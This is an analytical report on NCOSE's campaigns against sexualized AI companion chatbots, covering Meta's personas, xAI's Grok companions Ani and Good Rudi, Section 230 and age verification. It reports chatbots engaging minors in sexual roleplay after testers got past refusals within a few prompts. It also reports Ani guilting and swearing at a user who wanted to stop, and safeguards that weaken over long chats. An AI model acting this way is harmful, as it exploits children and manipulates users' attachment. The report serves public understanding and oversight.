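# The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's campaigns against sexualized AI chatbots

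## What NCOSE is and how companion chatbots work

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) is a US advocacy group that opposes pornography, prostitution and sexual abuse. It dates from 1962 and was called Morality in Media for most of its history. Since spring 2025 it has campaigned against chatbots from Meta, xAI, Character.AI and OpenAI that engage in sexual roleplay, in which the chatbot takes part in an imagined sexual or romantic scene with the user. Much of what NCOSE objects to involves children and would alarm almost anyone. But it also objects to these products when only adults use them, for reasons it held long before the chatbots existed.

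### From Morality in Media to NCOSE

Three New York clergymen of different faiths started the group as Operation Yorkville, and it became Morality in Media in 1968. It relied on obscenity law, under which sexual material that a court judges obscene has no free-speech protection. Its campaign to ban *Fanny Hill*, an eighteenth-century erotic novel, failed at the Supreme Court in 1966, but a member's complaint about a George Carlin comedy routine led to the 1978 ruling that lets the federal government penalize indecent broadcasts. By the 2000s prosecutors had largely lost interest in obscenity cases. The group forwarded about 67,000 obscenity complaints from the public to the Justice Department, which had helped pay for the work, but none led to a prosecution. Bob Peters, then its president, conceded that "the war is over and we have lost."

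NCOSE adopted its present name in 2015. Deseret News' *Standing up in the fight against sexual exploitation* presents the change as a response to technology, after Dawn Hawkins, who by then ran the organization, concluded that the internet and the phone had altered how abuse happens. The sociologist Ronald Weitzer offered a compatible interpretation, seeing a change of image "from morality to exploitation", with medical language replacing religious language.

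Marcel van der Watt, a former police officer in South Africa, has led the group since November 2024, according to NCOSE's *A Vision for the Future*. In mid-2026 NCOSE's *Meet Our Staff* listed him as president and chief executive. It also listed Haley McNamara as executive director and chief strategy officer, Dani Pinter as chief legal officer and director of the NCOSE Law Center, and Benjamin Bull as general counsel.

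NCOSE is a small organization that has grown fast. ProPublica's *National Center On Sexual Exploitation Inc*, a digest of the group's tax filings, puts revenue at $5.43 million in the year to June 2024, more than five times the 2014 figure. Contributions made up 99% of that revenue. According to NCOSE's *Finances*, its money comes solely from private individuals and private foundations. The same page lists a planned 2022 budget of $5.6 million, including $2.1 million for the Law Center.

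### Why it objects even when the user is an adult

NCOSE's central belief is that different kinds of sexual harm feed one another. In *Ending Exploitation Together*, McNamara lists sex trafficking, pornography, child sexual abuse, prostitution, partner violence and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and argues that none of them occurs in isolation. Van der Watt concluded from his police work that buyers' money creates the market that pimps and traffickers serve, that pornography shapes what buyers want, and that traffickers in turn record the women and children they sell. If they are right, nobody can fight trafficking while leaving adult pornography alone. Van der Watt's observations are evidence that the trades overlap in the places police investigated, but much weaker evidence of how much pornography has any connection with trafficking.

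The argument has to change for chatbots because there is no performer who could have been coerced. It has to rest on the chatbot's effect on the user. NCOSE's *The Peril and Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes "synthetic intimacy," in which a system tuned to keep someone emotionally engaged can create unhealthy attachment, reinforce harmful behavior and distort what the person expects of real relationships. NCOSE adds that even strict age checks would not fully solve this.

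That is a claim about psychology, and it would also count against a companion with no sexual content if that companion were absorbing enough. Many people who share NCOSE's alarm about children will disagree with the group on this point. They can believe that a 13-year-old should never have such a conversation but that an adult may choose to.

### What its critics say

Some of the criticism concerns the group's origins. Morality in Media belonged to the religious right. It opposed legal recognition for gay couples, and in 2009 it issued a statement linking gay marriage to mass murder. In December 2023 Hawkins, then chief executive, expressed "deep regret" for anti-LGBTQ remarks from before a change of leadership in 2011 and disavowed a press statement tying homosexuality to crime. Critics also often bring up a 1990s boycott of Disney over benefits for same-sex partners, but Hawkins said the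 group had found no record of it in its archives. Van der Watt speaks openly of his Christian faith and describes nonpartisanship as the foundation of the work.

A religious origin doesn't make a claim about a chatbot false, so the dispute over evidence matters more here. NCOSE drafted much of a Utah resolution that declared pornography a public health hazard, and more than a dozen other states adopted nearly the same text. No global health agency backs the claim. Kimberly Nelson and Emily Rothman, two public health researchers at Boston University, called the movement behind such resolutions "a political stunt, not reflective of best available evidence". The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a group that defends sexual freedom, complained in *Porn is Not a Public Health Crisis* (2024) that although the resolutions weren't binding, states began to treat them as evidence and based restrictive laws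 on them.

In *Public Health Harms of Pornography*, NCOSE responds that the experiments its critics want would be unethical, because researchers may not expose people to a suspected harm in order to measure it. It compares this to smoking, and argues that most studies therefore have to look for correlations, while accounts from police and service providers can help show whether a correlation is causal. The point about experiments is fair, but the case against tobacco rested on decades of large studies that followed smokers and non-smokers and kept finding the same thing. Police accounts are a poor substitute for such studies because police see the cases that went wrong.

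NCOSE was a principal supporter of FOSTA, a 2018 law that exposed websites to liability for sex trafficking and for promoting prostitution. Sex workers argue that the law made their work more dangerous by closing the sites where they advertised and screened clients. NCOSE also opposes decriminalizing sex work, a policy that Amnesty International and the World Health Organization support. It replies that buyers and traffickers should be punished, but that people in prostitution should not be and need help to leave.

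Free-speech critics suspect that NCOSE uses child protection to justify restricting what adults can see. Stephen Bates, who wrote a history of the group for *First Amendment Law Review* in 2010, thought that at times it "seemed to be using children as a pretext for a society-wide ban". NCOSE is fairly open about this wider aim. NCOSE's *Law Center* urges the Justice Department to enforce obscenity law against hardcore adult pornography, and says that its strategy, at full scale, could destroy the online pornography industry.

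### How it campaigns

NCOSE works in corporate advocacy, research, law and public policy, and a campaign against a company usually combines several of these. The group issues press statements, and its staff test the product to see what a child could come across. It also asks supporters to sign petitions, including one for the Senate to pass two AI bills. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products whose makers can be sued for harm, and the GUARD Act would require age checks on chatbots and keep minors from AI companions. NCOSE also leads the Coalition to End Sexual Exploitation, which has over 300 member organizations it can call on for joint letters.

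NCOSE's product tests can show that a product is able to produce sexual material, but not how often children encounter it. In 2017 NCOSE accused EBSCO, whose research databases many US schools use, of giving pupils a route to such material. EBSCO replied that it knew of no pupil who had used the databases in that way. It said the searches came from adults looking for graphic material, often on home computers without a school's filters. Tests of chatbots have the same limit.

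NCOSE's best-known tool is the Dirty Dozen List, which it has published annually since 2013. The list names twelve mainstream organizations that NCOSE accuses of enabling or profiting from sexual exploitation. *The 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026) includes xAI's chatbot Grok on the main list and Character.AI on a Watch List of companies that NCOSE is putting on notice. The list works by embarrassing companies, and its effects are hard to measure. NCOSE claims victories at Google, Netflix, TikTok, Walmart and elsewhere, but companies seldom confirm that its pressure led them to act. When Walmart removed *Cosmopolitan* from its checkout aisles in 2018, NCOSE claimed credit, but Walmart called the move primarily a business decision.

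Lawsuits are NCOSE's most expensive method. The Law Center acts as lead counsel or co-counsel, matches clients with other firms, and sometimes ghostwrites briefs. It models its work on the wave of lawsuits against the tobacco industry. In NCOSE's *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In*, the center's lawyers explain that they pick hard cases on purpose because only a hard case sets a new precedent. The center often loses as a result, and Section 230 is the most common reason.

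Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else supplied. The section also protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene or otherwise objectionable.

Morality in Media supported the 1996 act because of its limits on indecent material. The Supreme Court struck down those limits, but Section 230 remained in force. In *Prepared Written Testimony* to a House committee, Hawkins (2025) argued that Congress had meant to encourage websites to moderate sexual content and that companies now use the law as a shield. Her main example was the Law Center's suit against Twitter, now X. By her account, a 13-year-old's family asked the company to remove sexual abuse material of him and sent proof of his age, but Twitter replied that it had found no violation of its policies.

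In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company against much of the suit. The court revived claims that the company failed to report the material promptly, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face Child Sex Abuse Reporting Claims, 9th Circuit Rules* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to take the case in May 2026. In NCOSE's *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Child Exploitation Case Against Twitter (X)* (2026), Pinter said that the surviving claims would go forward and that Congress should end Section 230. The case concerns material that users posted. A chatbot composes its own replies, so it is much less clear that Section 230 covers them.

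### How a companion chatbot works

A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or character with whom the user forms an ongoing relationship. Character.AI and Replika are familiar examples.

A companion chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model has no settled name or character of its own. The persona comes from written instructions, normally hidden from the user, that describe the character's name, way of talking, history and feelings about the user. Each time the user sends a message, the software joins these instructions, the recent conversation and the new message into one text, and the model writes the continuation.

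The model usually keeps nothing from one chat to the next, so the software gives the persona a memory by storing past chats, or notes on them, and adding the relevant parts to that same text. The persona can then ask on Tuesday about the exam the user was dreading on Monday, or resume a romance where it stopped.

Companies train the model to decline some requests. They also add content filters, often separate programs that score the user's message or the reply for forbidden material and block whatever scores too high. Before either safeguard applies, an age gate determines whether someone may have an account and, on many services, which personas and filter settings the account gets.

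Sexual roleplay with a minor can get through at each of these points. If a child's account has an adult's birth date, the model and the filters may work as the company intended but treat the child as an adult. If the child mentions being in eighth grade halfway through a chat, the remark may have no effect unless the company has built a way for it to change the account's settings. Instructions to play a flirtatious persona make the model more likely to stay in character when it should stop. A filter that checks messages one at a time may miss that a long conversation has become sexual. Sometimes nothing malfunctions, because the company's own rules allow romantic talk with teenagers. NCOSE tends to argue that the outcomes are "predictable and even planned", and whether that is fair depends on which of these happened.

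Most of the argument about remedies concerns the age gate. A self-declared age is a birth date or year that the user types in and nobody checks. Age verification means checking it against evidence, such as an identity document or an estimate from an image of the user's face. In its 2026 Watch List, NCOSE faults Spotify for opening direct messages to anyone who claims to be 16 or older, and notes that Roblox now requires a facial estimate or an ID check before a user can chat.

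Age verification has drawbacks. A facial estimate can be off by a few years, which matters most for the 16- and 17-year-olds it has to distinguish from adults. For an ID check, adults must hand over a sensitive document before a private conversation. Verification also addresses only the first of the failures above, because a correctly identified teenager still depends on the rules, persona and filters that the company chose for teenagers.

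### How many teenagers use them

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% used one at least a few times a month.

The survey defined companions broadly, as digital friends or characters that users can text or talk with whenever they like, in conversations that feel personal. It counted general assistants such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them that way, but excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. The 72% therefore includes teenagers who once tried a fictional character for fun.

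The two headline figures also don't measure sexual use. About a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships, a category that combines romantic exchanges with friendship, emotional support and conversation practice. NCOSE cites other research on sexual use, in which sexual or romantic roleplay appeared in 63% of conversations at age 13. Because this is a share of conversations rather than children, a few heavy users could account for much of it.

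## April to September 2025: Meta's AI personas and the call to end legal immunity

NCOSE's campaign against Meta began with tests by The Wall Street Journal, published on April 26, 2025, in *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children*. After hearing of worries inside Meta, the newspaper's reporters spent several months posing as users of different ages in hundreds of conversations with chatbots on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp.

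### What the tests found

The reporters tested Meta AI, the company's official assistant, and personas that users had built with Meta's tools. Meta AI and many of the personas engaged in sexual roleplay with users who said they were minors, and sometimes escalated it. When testing began in January, Meta AI did this on Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. Adults could also have sexual roleplay with user-made personas that presented themselves as children. One persona that Meta recommended as popular claimed to be 12.

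Meta had paid celebrities including Kristen Bell, Judi Dench and John Cena up to seven figures to use their voices. According to the Journal's sources, Meta had assured the celebrities that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The tests produced such conversations in those voices too.

Meta AI often refused or steered a supposed minor toward something innocent, but testers regularly got past the refusals with little effort. Meta's staff had seen this too, and one employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts even after a user gave an age of 13.

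Some of the behavior resulted from Meta's decision to exempt romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content. At a hacker conference in 2023, contestants found Meta's chatbot much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset at their caution, and Meta made the exemption. Staff warned that this would give adults access to sexualized underage personas and give minors access to chatbots willing to have sexual roleplay with them. In late 2024, after long internal lobbying, Zuckerberg agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from user-made personas. This history comes mostly from unnamed employees, and Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

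### Meta's reply

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman described the scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who spend hours manipulating the product. Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025) reports Meta's figure that, over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received from Meta AI and from AI Studio, the company's tool for user-made personas.

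That is one response in 5,000. If teenagers got 100 million replies in a month, 20,000 would have been sexual, but those could have gone to a handful of users or to thousands. The count also depends on what Meta classified as sexual. Still, the figure is evidence about ordinary use, which the Journal's tests were not designed to measure. The claim of hours of manipulation is less convincing, because it doesn't fit the accounts registered to 13-year-olds or the employee's mention of a "few prompts".

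Despite its objections, Meta changed the product after The Wall Street Journal shared its findings. It created a version of Meta AI for teenage accounts that refused to go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Some personas that had claimed to be minors began to call themselves "ageless". Adults could still use romantic roleplay. In the days before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often allowed sexual scenarios with a user who claimed to be underage. The new protection also depended on the age that users had declared on their accounts.

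### The letter and the declaration

On May 7 NCOSE joined more than 80 organizations in a letter to Zuckerberg, published by Fairplay (2025), a group that opposes marketing to children. The signatories demanded that Meta immediately stop offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and remove any that imitate a child or teenager. They refused to accept parental controls or promises of better safeguards instead. The signatories included both the conservative Heritage Foundation and Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group.

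The letter was narrower than NCOSE's own position because it did not object to adults' sexual roleplay with adult personas, which probably made so broad a coalition possible. For minors, its objections went well beyond sexual content. The signatories argued that companion chatbots are unsuitable for children because children are more likely to become emotionally dependent on them. They cited studies of dependence in adults and reasoned that children would cope less well. This is plausible, but in 2025 researchers had little direct evidence. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, who studies children's relationships with technology at the University of Michigan, told the Journal that it was too early to say how such chatbots might help or harm development, though she thought unlimited access was risky at best.

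NCOSE also appealed to Congress. On May 12, NCOSE (2025) and a company called AngelQ announced a "National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety" and asked congressional leaders for hearings on Section 230. The headline listed over 60 organizations as signatories, but the count in the text included individual experts. NCOSE had already made Section 230 the only target of its 2025 Dirty Dozen List. Its president, Marcel van der Watt, asked Congress to "repeal or meaningfully reform" the law and compared AI products that harm children to defective toys.

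AngelQ makes an AI-powered browser for children aged 5 to 10, so it stood to gain commercially from parents' distrust of general-purpose chatbots. The legal demand is less clearly in its interest, since product liability for AI would also apply to AngelQ.

Officials also pressed Meta. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded that it withdraw chatbots capable of sexual or romantic conversation with minors, according to Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025). On May 27, the offices of 28 state attorneys general sent Meta six questions in a letter that the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published. They asked whether Meta had removed safeguards to allow sexual roleplay and whether minors could still use it.

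### Meta's written rules

On August 14, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The report, reprinted in Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, revealed that the rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to comment on a child's attractiveness. This made it harder to attribute most of the chatbots' conversations with minors to malfunction. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist.

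Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were mistakes and contradicted the company's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualizes children. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to release the revised rules.

NCOSE published *Congress Needs to Enact AI Safeguards* (2025) the next day. Its executive director, Haley McNamara, accused Meta of putting engagement ahead of safety and said NCOSE would support a congressional investigation of the company. In the statement, NCOSE asked for "commonsense" regulation but named no bill and did not mention Section 230.

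### NCOSE's "deadly design" article

NCOSE repeated its call for repeal in *Meta's AI Chatbot*, published after a Senate hearing on September 16. It called the product a "deadly design" and argued that Meta had ignored the deaths of teenagers who had used other companies' chatbots. The article accurately quotes a risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2025), which recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. Much of the article matches the reporting, but some of it goes further than the evidence.

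NCOSE wrote that Meta rolled out its chatbot in April 2025, but the chatbot was at least a year and a half old by then. It took part in the 2023 contest, and a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey after the Reuters report cites an earlier letter about Meta's chatbots, from September 2023. The date matters because an April 2025 launch would mean that Meta introduced the product after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death became national news in October 2024. Since the product already existed, the accurate charge is that Meta was too slow to change it.

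NCOSE's inference about teenagers is harder to judge. Meta's rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and NCOSE concluded from this that Meta thought such descriptions acceptable for 13- to 17-year-olds. The ban doesn't logically imply that, and Reuters did not report a rule that expressly permitted such descriptions. But people who write rules usually include an age limit because they mean to treat those above it differently, and the document also approved a romantic scene with a user who mentioned being in high school.

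*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported another rule, which prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. That rule concerns actions, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot could call a 15-year-old desirable. NCOSE's reading is a reasonable guess about a gap in the rules, but NCOSE should have presented it as a guess, not as what "Meta believes".

NCOSE also wrote that Meta had "deliberately designed" the chatbot to behave this way. The document set out what staff and contractors should tolerate when they trained the model, and it included a warning that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal. It therefore doesn't show that Meta was aiming for those answers. The Journal's account of the exemption for romantic roleplay is better evidence of a deliberate choice.

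### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's words?

NCOSE ends its article by blaming Section 230 for what it calls blanket immunity and demanding the law's repeal. Repeal would be the right remedy for Meta's chatbots only if Section 230 protects them.

Section 230 probably doesn't protect Meta AI's own replies. It covers information from another "information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Meta trained the model, wrote its instructions and set the rules for its answers, and no other person wrote the reply. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, drew the same distinction between letting a user post troubling content and producing it when she commented on the Reuters findings. She added that "legally we don't have the answers yet."

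A company could respond that its model only recombines other people's writing in answer to a user's prompt. That argument seems weak for a persona that Meta wrote itself. It is stronger for a persona made by a user, who supplied the character and perhaps its sexual theme, but Meta's model still composes each line.

If this is right, Congress would need only to confirm it. NCOSE's May statement included that narrower option: van der Watt wanted the law to make clear that AI-created content gets no protection. In Hendrix's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America also asked for clarity that Section 230 doesn't apply, as part of a longer list of rules for AI companies. By September, NCOSE had dropped the narrower option and wrote that the law "must be repealed".

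Courts have also begun to let some claims against Meta proceed under existing law. New Mexico sued the company in December 2023 over the design of its platforms and its public statements about their safety, deliberately avoiding claims that treated it as a publisher. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The judge then rejected Meta's Section 230 defense and ordered it to pay another $567 million. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts likewise ruled that Section 230 does not bar that state's claims over Meta's design. Although these cases are about social networks, they make "blanket immunity" too strong a description by 2026, and a company that can be liable for how it designs a feed will struggle to claim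 immunity for its AI personas.

### What repeal or the AI LEAD Act would achieve

Repeal would remove a defense without creating a right to sue. A family would still need a legal claim that fits what the chatbot did and proof that the chatbot caused the harm. Meta could also argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, addresses the first problem more directly. It would class AI systems as products, which would let a family argue that a chatbot was defective because it had sexual conversations with a child. This seems to fit what Meta's tests and documents revealed better than repeal does. Evidence that staff had warned about the danger and that a safer version for teenagers was feasible is the kind that product cases often depend on.

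Proving causation would remain difficult. Robert Mahari of Stanford told Hendrix that the link between an AI companion and a real-world harm tends to be complex, and that he expected rules on responsible design to work better than liability. He was discussing a man with a cognitive impairment who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was real. His objection is weaker when a chatbot engages in sexual roleplay with a 13-year-old, because the conversation itself is arguably the injury. But a lawsuit would still come after the child had been hurt. The letter demanded that minors not have companion chatbots at all, which would require a direct prohibition like the one in the GUARD Act.

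NCOSE also objects to sexual roleplay between an adult and an adult persona, but neither repeal nor product liability would do much about it. An adult who chose and enjoyed the conversation would have trouble identifying a defect or an injury. Mahari, too, worried that a focus on age checks would leave lonely adults unprotected, but he thought AI companions could have value and opposed a wholesale ban.

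### The case against repeal

The main objection to repeal is that most of what Section 230 protects is unrelated to chatbots, such as product reviews, comment sections, hobby forums and volunteer-written encyclopedias. Defenders of the law argue that small services couldn't afford to fight lawsuits over what their users write. A company the size of Meta could, but it would have good reason to delete anything that might prompt a lawsuit, including a truthful accusation of abuse against someone rich enough to sue.

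Repeal might also discourage moderation, which NCOSE says companies already do too little of. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 case, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year in part to remove that incentive.

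NCOSE replies that families harmed online typically lose before a court hears the merits of their case. That is a serious problem and a good argument for exceptions where a company's own conduct is at issue. An exception for text that a company's model generates would cover Meta's chatbots without affecting the forums.

### Meta's teen settings and the 2026 court orders

In September 2025 NCOSE complained that parents could neither disable Meta's chatbot nor monitor their children's messages to it. Meta has since addressed part of this complaint. *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta announced these alerts in July 2026. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the parental supervision that Meta brought to the app on October 5. Parents who turn it on can see the topics a teenager has asked about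 over the past seven days, but not the conversations. This preserves some of the teenager's privacy, but a parent who sees only that a chat was about relationships may not learn that it became sexual. Teenagers also get a "13+" content setting by default, and parents can choose a stricter one.

The New Mexico ruling of August 2026 requires safety measures that include restrictions on AI chatbots. Its practical effect is uncertain. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the measures apply only to children in that state, that Meta has no deadline to introduce them and that the company will appeal.

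A much larger settlement followed on August 26, when a federal judge approved an agreement between Meta and the attorneys general of most states. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.2 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The case concerned addictive design and children's data on Facebook and Instagram, but the terms on age could also affect chatbots. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta must adopt a system for assessing users' ages within a year. It must then treat new users who claim to be adults as teenagers if it hasn't assessed their age within 14 days. If Meta applies the same classification to Meta AI, a child will no longer get the adult version just by typing a false birth date.

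The attorneys general are still pursuing the subject. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern," according to Whitford and Miller (2026) in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*.

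## From July 2025: Grok's Ani, spicy modes and Good Rudi

Meta had dismissed the sexual roleplay that reporters found on its apps as fringe, but Elon Musk's company xAI promoted such roleplay. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok, and Musk urged his followers to try them, sharing a clip of one called Ani dancing in underwear. Since Ani was plainly sexual, NCOSE had to show that children could access it or persuade people that adults shouldn't have it either.

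### How Ani worked

Ani is a blonde anime character in fishnet stockings, with a stated age of 22. xAI's instructions described her as a codependent, extremely jealous girlfriend who was "CRAZY IN LOVE" with the user, according to excerpts from the newsletter Platformer in 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots*. Daily Citizen's *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot* quotes another instruction to be explicit most of the time once a user had engaged repeatedly.

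Conger reported in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (New York Times, October 2025) that the app gave users points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. As they rose through the levels, they unlocked more sexual content, such as the ability to strip Ani to lingerie. Users had to keep talking to get more, so the sexual content worked as a reward for attachment. This is closer to what NCOSE means by "synthetic intimacy" than anything reporters found at Meta.

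A user named Carlos told Conger that he regretted his sexual conversations with Ani. He said that when he told the chatbot he was married and wanted to stop, it swore at him and expressed jealousy. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but it matches the chatbot's instructions. Another user, Vivian, spent hours a day with Valentine, Ani's male counterpart, and said the chatbot had made her happier and led her to write poetry again.

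Musk has said that the companions will strengthen people's real-world connections, and in August 2025 he predicted that they would raise the birth rate. He called the prediction counterintuitive, and a persona that resents the user's wife seems unlikely to have either effect. xAI did not respond when The New York Times asked what safeguards the companions had.

### Price, age rating and Kids Mode

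Sources disagree about who could use Ani at launch. The Christian Post's *NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's 'pornified' AI companion* said access required a $300-a-month subscription. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* said it required SuperGrok. An Apple store listing from that September priced SuperGrok at $30 and SuperGrok Heavy at $300, so The Christian Post may have meant the top tier. Daily Citizen, a publication of the Christian group Focus on the Family, wrote that users of all ages could reach the characters through the iPhone app. The price matters because few 13-year-olds can spend $300 a month, but a $30 charge might go unnoticed on a parent's account.

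By October the app offered Ani to anyone whose self-declared age was that of an adult.

Apple's store rated the app 12+ and labeled its suggestive themes "infrequent/mild". Casey Newton of Platformer found that Ani would readily describe sex, so the rating was wrong. Apple's rules also prohibit overtly sexual material in any app, so it is doubtful that the app belonged in the store in that form. NCOSE's podcast page *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions* asked followers to complain to Apple and claimed that Ani became explicit before the user had switched on spicy mode.

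The evidence that Kids Mode failed to block Ani at launch is weaker because it comes from one X user, whose post The Christian Post relayed. The user could still talk to Ani with Kids Mode on, but the app stopped the conversation when the user claimed to be underage or asked Ani to be. So parents could not rely on Kids Mode to block Ani, although some safeguard against sexualizing minors was working in that user's conversations.

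### From removing Ani to checking ages

NCOSE's first demand, in July 2025, was that X remove Ani. Haley McNamara, then a senior vice president, argued that the character objectified girls and women and encouraged "sexual entitlement" by catering to users' demands. Those objections apply to users of any age, but she also criticized the lack of age verification. X did not respond to The Christian Post's request for comment.

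McNamara also said that, "with minimal testing", Ani had described itself as a child and eroticized violence. NCOSE's article, which Daily Citizen quotes, said that Ani "could be used" to simulate sexual fantasies about children in an ongoing conversation. That wording suggests that the tester steered the persona toward such content. NCOSE published neither a protocol nor a full transcript, so outsiders cannot tell how much steering it took or why this tester got past a refusal that the X user encountered.

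The steering matters less than usual for this finding, because a chatbot should refuse to sexualize a child no matter who brings it up, and one failure is enough to show that the safeguard is unreliable. But the test can't show that Ani would introduce such a theme to a user who hadn't asked for it.

On July 19 Musk announced Baby Grok, a separate app that he said would be dedicated to "kid-friendly content", as The Christian Post reported. Three days later NCOSE called on X to drop the plan. NCOSE's *X’s Track Record of Perpetuating Sexual Exploitation* (2025) sets two conditions for trusting X with such an app: removing the sexual chatbot and banning pornography from X altogether. The pornography ban was an old NCOSE aim, only loosely connected to Baby Grok. Children were already using a product with Ani in it, and a properly separate app might have been safer if xAI built it well, but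 Kids Mode gave little reason to expect that it would.

On October 7 NCOSE changed its main demand. *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification* (2025) asked for safeguards and strict age verification to keep children away from the chatbot, and praised the AI LEAD Act. It didn't repeat the call to remove Ani, although McNamara said in the statement that sexualized chatbots were "damaging to adults" and even more so to children.

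### Common Sense Media's tests with teen accounts

The best evidence about what teenagers could encounter came from Common Sense Media, whose *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) describes tests run from November 2025 to January 22, 2026. The testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17, some giving a true age in the app and some a false one. They tried free and paid plans on the iPhone app, the website and Grok's account on X, with Kids Mode on and off. They didn't bypass safeguards with sophisticated methods that most teenagers wouldn't have.

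Grok's website never asked for the user's age, so children could use the adult companions. The app asked for an age but didn't verify it. Grok also continued despite hints that a user was a minor, such as mentions of classes and parents. It occasionally asked whether the user was 18, but answering yes was enough to continue.

Teenagers who gave their real age got a restricted version with one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi, and seem to have had no access to Ani. In prolonged conversations, however, Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and engaged in sexual roleplay. The image generator also produced sexualized pictures with Kids Mode on. This is a more serious failure than not catching a false birth date, because xAI knew these users' stated ages and had chosen the companion for them.

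The testers also found that streaks of regular use unlocked clothing for the companions, and that the app sent notifications inviting users back, sometimes to a sexual scene. Common Sense Media rated the risk "unacceptable" and advised parents not to let teenagers use Grok.

Compared with NCOSE's tests, this assessment covered far more of the product and explained how the testers worked. But the description of the method doesn't give the number of conversations or how long Good Rudi took to produce explicit material, so a parent can't tell how quickly a typical teenager would reach it, if at all. Common Sense Media also wasn't a neutral party, since it had joined a complaint asking for enforcement against xAI.

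### Good Rudi and the demand of April 2026

NCOSE (2026) published its own test of Good Rudi on April 15. When a researcher opened a conversation, the persona offered a childish story. "After some prompting", the researcher got past the safeguards and received a graphic story about two adults. NCOSE considered the story too explicit to publish.

The default behavior was therefore appropriate, and the safeguard failed only when an adult tried to get around it. NCOSE didn't specify how many prompts this took or what age was listed on the account. A curious 14-year-old might well do the same, but a younger child who wants a story about a panda probably wouldn't. The test alone supports McNamara's claim that Good Rudi "has the capability" to tell such stories, but not the impression, encouraged by the press release's headline, that children using the persona normally would hear them.

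The test is stronger evidence when considered with Common Sense Media's, because the two organizations got explicit material from the same persona about three months apart. In the earlier tests, the safeguards weakened as the conversation went on. If the cause was the same, xAI had not fixed a publicly reported flaw in its companion for teenagers.

NCOSE called on xAI to stop giving children access to Good Rudi. It also said it had asked for robust age verification and for the removal of Grok's ability to generate sexually graphic content. McNamara complained that Grok still relied on a self-reported birth year, which users could easily change.

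### Can NCOSE want both removal and an age check?

A group can want a product gone and still want an age check as a minimum for as long as it exists, as many opponents of tobacco do. Asking for the check is also practical, because a legislature can probably require one for sexual chatbots. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify ages. A ban on otherwise lawful sexual roleplay for adults would face a much harder First Amendment challenge, so NCOSE has to rely on persuading xAI or Apple to remove the product.

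But NCOSE didn't present the October demand as a minimum. If xAI had introduced strict age verification that month, it would have met the main request while still selling adults a product that NCOSE says has "inherent dangers" for them. NCOSE would then have had to accept this or make a new demand, and xAI could fairly have complained that the terms had changed. The April statement better reflects the group's beliefs.

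An age check would also not have fixed the failure that both organizations found in Good Rudi, because that is the companion given to users correctly identified as teenagers. Fixing it requires a better model and filter, or removing the companion. Age verification would still be of some use under a ban on graphic output, because filters miss some of it and a child can become attached to a persona that never says anything explicit.

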